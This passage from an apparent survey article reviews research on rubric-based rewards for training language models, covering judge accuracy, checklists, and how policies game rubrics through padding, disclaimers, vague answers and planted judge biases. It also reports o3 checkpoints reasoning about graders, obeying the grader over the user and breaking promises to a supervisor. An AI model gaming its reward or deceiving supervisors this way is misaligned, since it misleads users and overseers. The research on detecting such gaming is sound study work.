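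Their question about the patient with dangerously acidic blood shows how this happens. The standard formula multiplies the patient's base deficit of 40 by his weight of 65 kg and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate. But the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. GPT-4o-mini needs this medical knowledge to apply the criterion "contains correct information". A judge that only checks the arithmetic could pass an answer that recommends the full 780 mEq. The prompt-specific criterion includes the 150 mEq figure, so the rubric's writer needs the medical knowledge once, and the judge only has to look for the figure in each answer.

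Vagueness isn't the only possible reason for the poor result. Four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria can produce only five different rewards, so many answers in a GRPO group will tie. The prompt-specific rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria with unequal weights and can separate answers more finely. (A later section covers how many criteria a rubric needs.)

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared four levels of specificity, though only for judging and not for training. Judges from the Qwen family graded pairs of answers to HealthBench questions in four ways:

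- with a single score and no rubric
- against five fixed axes, such as accuracy and completeness
- against 37 criteria that many questions share
- against criteria that physicians wrote for the particular question

The judges picked the better answer most reliably with the question-specific criteria. The shared criteria also did better than no rubric, but the paper doesn't claim this for the five axes. The judges often marked the coarser criteria as met by both answers, which left many ties.

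However, the way Dhole and Agichtein produced the worse answers favoured the question-specific criteria. A physician wrote each good answer, while a language model wrote each bad one by answering the same question using rubrics from other, randomly chosen questions. The bad answer may be well organised and sensible but cover the wrong points, so criteria that list the right points make it easy to identify. Ranking two answers that both cover the right points would be a harder test of the criteria.

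A model asked for specific criteria may still write general ones. In one HealthBench question, a user in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria include raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and not pushing the cord back in. Qwen3-14B, given only the question, wrote sound but general criteria, such as recommending immediate transfer and not playing down the urgency. When Dhole and Agichtein also gave it rubrics from similar questions, its criteria became more specific but more repetitive. Across 300 questions, the correlation between scores from its rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55.

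### Checklists against reward models

The strongest alternative to a rubric is a reward model trained on many human preferences, not a judge asked a vague question. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists with both.

The researchers took 130,000 instructions that real users had given chatbots. Four small models wrote answers of varying quality to each one, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read these and listed ways an answer could fail. It phrased each as a yes-or-no question and gave it a weight of up to 100. The same model then graded two new answers to each instruction. Although the questions were yes-or-no, it scored each answer on every question from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 attempts. If code could check a question exactly, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three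 times, a short program checked it too, and the researchers averaged the two results.

They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. The single-score baseline used the same judge, scale and 25 attempts, but no checklist.

| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
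| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Single score from the same judge | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench measure how well answers meet explicit requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's.

Training on the single score made the model slightly worse on all four benchmarks, and one example suggests why. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, the same judge gave them 95.2 and 0. The program for this prompt passed both answers, so code alone would also have missed the problem.

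The comparison with Skywork doesn't support the paper's title. Checklists did better on the two benchmarks with explicit requirements, but Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and far ahead on AlpacaEval. This is expected, because a checklist spells out requirements, while a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer overall.

The checklists were also less accurate than the reward models at picking the better answer on RewardBench. They scored 71.4% on its safety questions, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. As with the graded labels discussed earlier, benchmark accuracy poorly predicted what a model would learn from the reward.

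Basing the checklist items on actual failures seems to have helped. When the large model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, the trained policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench, compared with 75.3 for the failure-based checklists, though its InFoBench score hardly changed. Viswanathan and colleagues suspect that checklists written without sample answers tend to repeat the instruction and add little.

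Their early experiments also produced a clear case of gaming, in which models trained to satisfy checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For example, someone who asked for a letter of complaint might get a description of a letter with a polite opening, the facts and a request for a refund. A judge checking that description against the list could find every item mentioned, even though the model hadn't written the letter.

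To prevent this, the researchers added one "universal requirement" to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. Under this requirement, the answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and its tone must suit the context. Because the criterion is generic and rather vague, it can catch faults that nobody listed in advance, like the word "correct" in the ibuprofen example.

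Neither the gains nor the repair shows how well checklists would work as a reward in longer training. The DPO pairs came from the model before training began, so the policy couldn't try new answers during training and learn which ones the judge would overrate. Under GRPO, the policy generates new answers at every step, so it could learn this.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric that catches failures may not help much once most answers pass it. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in ranking the best answers, and they support this with a theorem.

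They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting model's answers, so 0.9 means better than 90% of them. The proxy reward gives each answer a score $u$. It may put the answers in the wrong order, but its scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. If training reaches the ideal policy described in the previous section, the true quality of its answers is a weighted average:

$$\text{average quality} = \int_0^1 q(u)\, w(u)\, du \quad \text{with} \quad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

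Here $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers with proxy score $u$, and $w(u)$ is how strongly training favours them. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The KL divergence from the starting model depends only on $\beta$, so we can compare proxies with different errors at the same divergence.

The exponential gives the most weight to answers with high proxy scores. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest proxy scores make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and the lower half makes up less than 1%. Average quality is 0.90 with a perfect proxy, and it stays at 0.90 if the proxy reverses the order of the worse half of the answers. It drops to 0.60 if the proxy reverses the order of the better half.

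The second error also produces the usual overoptimization curve. As $\beta$ shrinks and training optimizes the proxy more strongly, average quality rises from 0.50 to about 0.63, then falls back towards 0.50. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy can get close to the best possible result even if it ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly.

The theorem applies more narrowly than this suggests. It assumes that two equally good answers always get the same proxy score, which rules out a bonus for padding. The exponential also applies to the proxy score, not to true quality, so a poor answer can do great harm if the proxy scores it near the top. Some reward models made this kind of error when they scored persuasive falsehoods above corrections. Most of the errors that Zhang and colleagues examine only change the order within the excellent answers or within the poor ones.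 The formula shows that a proxy must be accurate among the answers it scores highly, which may not be good answers.

The researchers refine a rubric by adding criteria that separate answers the current version can't. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers use it to score a pool of answers from strong models and pick the top two. GPT-4.1 compares these two and adds or rewrites criteria to capture what distinguishes them. The cycle repeats with the new rubric.

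In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a dangerous clot in a vein behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. The revised rubric adds criteria for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for noting other nerves that may be affected. One answer then scores 25 out of 27 and the other 22.

To test whether the revisions improved training, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each version of the rubrics. They also tried Bradley-Terry reward models, trained on GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of answers. The table gives the results for medical prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 picked the trained model's answer over that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

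| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers added | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| First rubric, from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised once, using two good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised once, using two excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
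| The same, with answers from 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The first rubric did no better than a reward model that outputs a single score, and had a lower win rate. Specific criteria did better only after they were revised. The rubric format alone can't explain the gain, because the revisions also drew on answers from stronger models. But when the researchers gave a reward model Gemini's answers, its win rate rose while its HealthBench score did not change. They suggest that it had learned surface features that appeal to an AI judge. A written criterion such as "mentions urgent imaging" is less likely to reward those features.

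In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubric, or on one revised with a single pair, peaked early and then quickly got worse. Policies trained on the most thoroughly revised rubrics also got worse, but much later.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong answers, counting ties as errors. Agreement rose from 40.3% with the first rubric to 49.2% after four revisions using answers from one model, which fits the theory. Agreement was slightly lower, at 47.9%, when the answers came from 16 models, but training with that rubric produced the best policy, so accuracy among strong answers can't be the whole explanation.

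GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. The researchers deliberately used one model for both roles, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model, to keep disagreements between writer and judge out of the results. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, not whether people would agree. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose, but that test is graded by rubric too.

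### Right answers, unsound steps

A program can grade a math problem without a rubric by comparing the final answer with the known one. But this reward is coarse, and a policy can earn it with bad reasoning. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) read solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on final answers and found six kinds of unsound reasoning behind correct results. They were most concerned about the "miracle step", in which a confused derivation suddenly arrives at the right answer. Memorized answers may be part of the cause. When the model had to answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults.

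To reward sound reasoning, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at these faults. They then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10, given the problem and its rubric. As in the HealthBench comparison, the policy still receives one number, but the grader bases it on specific criteria.

| | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
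| At least one correct final answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| At least one correct answer with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Steps that ignore a necessary condition | 232 | 113 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The first two rows are shares of the problems in AIME 2024, a high-school competition. Rubric training raised both, so the more demanding reward did not reduce the policy's correct answers. Harmless errors became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more complete derivations with more chances for mistakes.

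They argue that the extra length isn't a form of gaming, because longer solutions were less likely to be verified as correct, with a correlation of −0.24. But this correlation doesn't rule out gaming, because it doesn't show whether longer solutions earned higher rubric scores without being sounder. The rubric scorer did make errors that a policy could exploit, since 17.6% of the solutions it rated 10 out of 10 had unsound reasoning.

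The same study compared problem-specific rubrics with a generic standard. A Qwen model given only the six types of fault detected unsound solutions with an F1 score of 0.55, while the rubric scorer reached 0.69. F1 accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. But the rubric scorer had been trained on Gemini's grades and the other model hadn't, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of that training. Gemini also verified the solutions in the final test, although its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts.

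A single score for a whole solution also gives right and wrong steps the same reward, as with the ibuprofen answer that contained one wrong dose. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions from another Qwen model and found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, while 49.9% were right in solutions with an incorrect one. The paper assigns rubric criteria to each step and rewards the steps separately. It reports better results than its reinforcement-learning baselines on six reasoning benchmarks, with fewer solutions that repeatedly loop through self-correction.

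## How do models game a detailed rubric?

A policy can raise its score on a detailed rubric without writing better answers. The judge may mistakenly give it credit for criteria its answers don't meet. Its answers may also meet the criteria but get worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, measured the two problems separately.

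They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping other settings the same. Their reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Mistakes in the policy's favour matter most in training. GPT-4o-mini gave credit where the panel did not on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

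### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

As training goes on, the judge marks more criteria as met. Some of the new credit reflects better answers, and some is mistaken. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on the same 300 prompts every 25 training steps and picked out the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel models reject:

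$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the ibuprofen rubric from the first section, the judge might newly credit an answer with mentioning the kidney risk (weight 3), advising a visit to a pharmacist (3), naming an alternative (2) and explaining the effect on blood pressure (1). If the panel finds neither the kidney risk nor the blood pressure explanation in the answer, the exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/9, or 44%.

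| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing, while the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, compared with 0.316 at step 450 with the strong judge. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The HealthBench scores that Gunjal and colleagues reported, also graded by GPT-4o-mini, may include some of this false credit.

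The exploitation rate can also rise even if the policy has learned no new way to fool the judge. When a borderline criterion gains and loses credit at random, the credit counts as new each time it returns. Such cases make up more of the new credits once the policy stops improving. The growing gap between the judge's reward and the panel's is stronger evidence of gaming because it doesn't depend on which credits are new.

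The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, did about as well with a score of about 80. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel may be wrong, so the strong judge's exploitation rate of 15% to 28% may include credits that were deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they count a credit as exploitation only if all three panel models reject it, but this holds only if the panel is rarely too strict.

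*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects. This includes old credits as well as new ones, so it measures how much the training judge overrates the policy overall.

### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each mistake, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into types. The table illustrates all three types with invented answers, graded on one criterion from their rubrics. The criterion requires the answer to say that during pregnancy, plasma (the liquid part of blood) increases more than red cells do, which dilutes the blood.

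| Mistake | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly earns the credit |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cells do." (Nothing about dilution) |
| The judge assumes content that the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | "Blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy." (The judge fills in the reason) |
| The judge accepts a loose match on the topic | 29.4% | "Pregnancy causes important changes in the blood." |

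The study didn't test new wording, but the types suggest where rewording would help. Compound criteria are the easiest to repair. If the writer splits the pregnancy criterion in two, an answer that leaves out dilution loses credit for that part. In nearly half of the cases of assumed content, the answer made the main claim but lacked a required reason or qualification, and splitting the criterion would help there too.

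Rubric writers also need to state when an answer must mention every item in a list. The grading instructions told judges that an answer doesn't have to mention them all if the criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including".

Loose matches are harder to prevent. A criterion like "Discusses changes in the blood" allows them, and naming the exact claim would help. But the pregnancy criterion already names the claim, and a judge that fails to apply it may also fail to apply a stricter version. Likewise, changing "states" to "explicitly states" helps only if the judge follows the instruction.

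The rubric's wording can't be the main cause of the weak judge's mistakes. Both judges read the same criteria and the same instruction to refuse credit if any part was missing, yet GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that judges disagreed about explicit criteria because some were stricter than others. In one example, the answer had to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer said overriding it could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini was still lenient. The study excluded about a quarter of 25,600 training answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the excluded answers.

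The mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this similarity reflects basic limits on checking rubrics with language models. It could also come from how the mistakes were sorted, since the same two models described and classified every case.

A judge that accepts loose matches can train a policy to be vague. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when a generic statement earns the credit meant for specific information. Suppose one answer about the patient with acidic blood recommends 150 mEq of bicarbonate, and another recommends "careful correction of the acidity". If the judge credits both, that criterion no longer separates them, and GRPO gives the vague answer the larger advantage if it meets one more of the other criteria.

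### Detecting stalled progress without a judge

Having three frontier models check every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate how likely the policy is to write those same answers with and without the rubric:

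$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative because the policy saw the rubric when it wrote the answers. If $\Delta$ is −0.3, a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, $\Delta$ gets closer to zero.

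This works only if answers written with the rubric are good. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model's answers a reward of 0.75 when the model could see the rubric, about twice the highest reward in the weak-judge run without the rubric. Answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so a shrinking gap meant that the policy's answers without the rubric were approaching that quality.

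In all four runs, $\Delta$ rose and fell with the panel's reward (correlation 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end of training, so it didn't show when progress had stopped. Stopping too late lowered the panel's reward only slightly, however. Across three policy sizes in medicine, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points out of 100 in panel reward, while choosing the one with the highest $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13.

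The gap doesn't show why progress stopped, because a policy that has started to exploit its judge may look the same as one that has learned all it can. The gap also doesn't measure faults that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the answers had become worse in several other ways.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

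To measure those other changes, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained models on 500 medical prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
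|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Overall ratings also fell in the other three runs, but less with the strong judge. In medicine they fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. A better judge reduces the damage but can't penalise faults the rubric leaves out.

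The judges without rubrics still had definitions of the five qualities in the table, and instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. In effect, this was a generic rubric aimed at the faults the trained policy had developed. Padding also counted against an answer under both conciseness and relevance. The 78.4% preference might have been smaller if the judges had simply chosen the more useful answer.

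The score for factual correctness depends on the number of errors, not the share of claims that are wrong. Under these instructions, an answer with one error in ten claims should get about a 5, and an answer with three errors in thirty about a 3, although both are 90% accurate. The additional errors can do more harm to a reader, but the lower score doesn't mean that the longer answer's claims are less reliable on average.

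### Why rubrics miss faults

A rubric writer can list what a good answer about ibuprofen should contain, such as warnings about blood pressure and the kidneys, and an alternative painkiller. Faults are much harder to list, because the answer could give any of countless wrong doses, invent a drug interaction or bury the warnings under advice about salt. The policy may also develop faults during training that no earlier answer contained.

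A criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers many faults, but it works only if the judge knows enough to spot them. The same is true of "contains correct information" in the acidic-blood example.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics by what they check. Criteria about what to include carried 90.2% of the weight, criteria about what to avoid carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fit neither group. The table also shows how often the policy met each kind of criterion before and after training with the strong judge.

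| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All things to include** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
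| Makes no errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something else, such as made-up details | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All things to avoid** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Disclaimers increased most, by 35 percentage points, while criteria that require specific facts rose by about 13 points. A policy can add "consult your doctor" to almost any medical answer, but it needs knowledge to supply specific facts.

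*Eat Your Precision* (2026) separates the two groups of criteria by their wording. It classifies "correctly states that X" as a criterion about what to include, because it requires one particular fact. A judge applying this criterion can ignore a false statement in the response's next sentence.

Under these weights, a model can raise its expected score by adding claims, even if some of them are wrong. Suppose an extra sentence has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion worth 4% of the weight and a 10% chance of containing an error. The sentence gains an average of 1.2 points out of 100. If an error makes the response fail every criterion that checks for errors, the average loss is 0.36 points, and further errors don't lower the score any more.

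This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints. Answers that met more criteria for things to include tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more of these criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect, so the longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

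The researchers also tested the policy on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. They link the small drop to HealthBench giving 22.5% of its weight to things answers should avoid. But the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance can't have influenced its answers. Quality may have fallen less because the answers became only 1.7 times as long, instead of 2.8 times.

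A direct test, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for later work, would train one policy on the existing rubrics and another on the same rubrics with more weight on faults. They also ran each setup only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs, and they used AI judges to rate quality. A later section considers another explanation, that the method of combining verdicts encourages this behaviour. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing faulty rubrics before training starts.

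### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades the answer against a rubric and a second looks for a single irrelevant feature. If the feature is present, the policy gets a bonus:

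$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers also track the clean reward. They planted one of four biases in each run, favouring particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They tested each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

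Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues say it began once the proxy reward had moved well above the clean reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
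|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

In both datasets, gaming began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Early training made good answers more likely, which also made the feature more common. Long answers may become more common in the same way. With only three runs per dataset, the pattern could be a coincidence.

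After gaming started, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The layout bias spread more slowly, probably because the small policy had trouble producing the layout. When told directly to use it, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A larger bonus made policies discover biases sooner but hardly changed how fast the layout spread. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without gaming, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover its value in the time available.

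Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. With the other planted biases, the score still rose, but by less. Because the bonus was the intended difference between the runs, these results are stronger evidence of causation than the correlations found by Mahmoud and colleagues. However, they come from one small model and don't show how often real judges have biases this strong. The "clean" judge may also have biases.

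Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for gaming in training logs without seeing the clean reward or knowing the bias. Its best version estimated when gaming began with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs. A single boastful answer may look harmless, but comparing early and late answers shows that the model has come to boast regularly.

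### Models that reason about their grader

A policy can learn all of these habits without any beliefs about a grader, but some models also reason about what a grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

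One study examined checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request and gave an even number. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

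A model may mention a grader without being influenced by it, so the researchers changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on made-up documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other's claimed the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

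| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so the main change came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also grew during training, by amounts that varied between tasks.

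Learning to game rewards may make a model more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one style test, the grader's influence on gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after that training, and its influence on Kimi K2.5 rose from 2 to 15.

Reasoning about a grader doesn't always lead to gaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, describes an earlier study of the same o3 training. Reasoning about rewards and oversight increased, even in a task where the model's total reasoning stayed about the same length. Yet the observed rate of successful reward hacking during training remained very low. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, questions how Schoen and Nitishinskaya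 interpret their transcripts.

None of these experiments compared rubrics with other kinds of reward, so they don't show whether detailed rubrics make models more reward-seeking. They do raise a problem for developers who fix a loophole by changing the rubric. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes its grader rewards. If a developer adds a criterion against self-praise, for example, the model might stop boasting only where it expects that criterion to apply.

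## How many criteria should a rubric have, and how narrow should they be?

A rubric grows each time a developer adds a criterion to close a loophole. Developers also have to choose how much each criterion covers. For example, "explains the risks of ibuprofen" is one broad criterion, while "says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" and "says that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys" are two narrow ones.

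Like the prompt-specific rubrics discussed earlier, narrow criteria are easier to check and leave fewer ties. An answer that names both risks and one that names only blood pressure may both meet the broad criterion "explains the risks", but a narrow criterion for each risk gives the first answer two points and the second only one.

Longer lists take more compute to apply. With 8 answers and 30 criteria, a judge that checks each criterion in a separate call makes 240 calls, compared with 8 if it scores each answer once against the whole rubric. Criteria also overlap. If the ibuprofen rubric also asks for "at least one serious side effect", a sentence about the kidneys earns credit twice, so mentioning them counts for more than anyone intended.

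Overlap limits how much noise a longer list can remove. Suppose the judge's errors on any two criteria have a correlation of $\rho$, perhaps because a confident tone sways it on both. Averaging $k$ equally weighted verdicts then removes as much noise as averaging this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 0.2, ten criteria are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and thirty are equivalent to 4.4. Adding more criteria can't raise this number above 5.

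Narrow criteria can also miss errors they don't cover. For example, none of the six criteria in the first section's ibuprofen rubric would catch a wrong dose. Narrow criteria can also build their writer's mistakes into the reward. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a model-written rubric on stroke prevention that rewarded answers for recommending warfarin and a newer anticoagulant together for a time, which conflicts with standard practice. A judge that applies this criterion faithfully rewards bad advice. If the criterion had been "follows current guidelines", a judge with medical knowledge could have marked the advice down.

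### An experiment with four sizes

In Mei and colleagues' method, a language model searches over several rounds for facts relevant to each question and for common mistakes, then turns what it finds into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets.

To test the effect of rubric size, they trained four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, changing only how many topics and criteria they asked the rubric writer for. The first three benchmarks in the table test research with a search tool, and the other three test expert knowledge and reasoning.

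| Criteria requested | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | LocalSearch Bench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| 15–25 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 52.0 | 74.0 | 80.8 |
| 25–30 | 70.3 | 41.7 | 36.3 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 83.0 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 54.0 | 73.3 | 79.8 |

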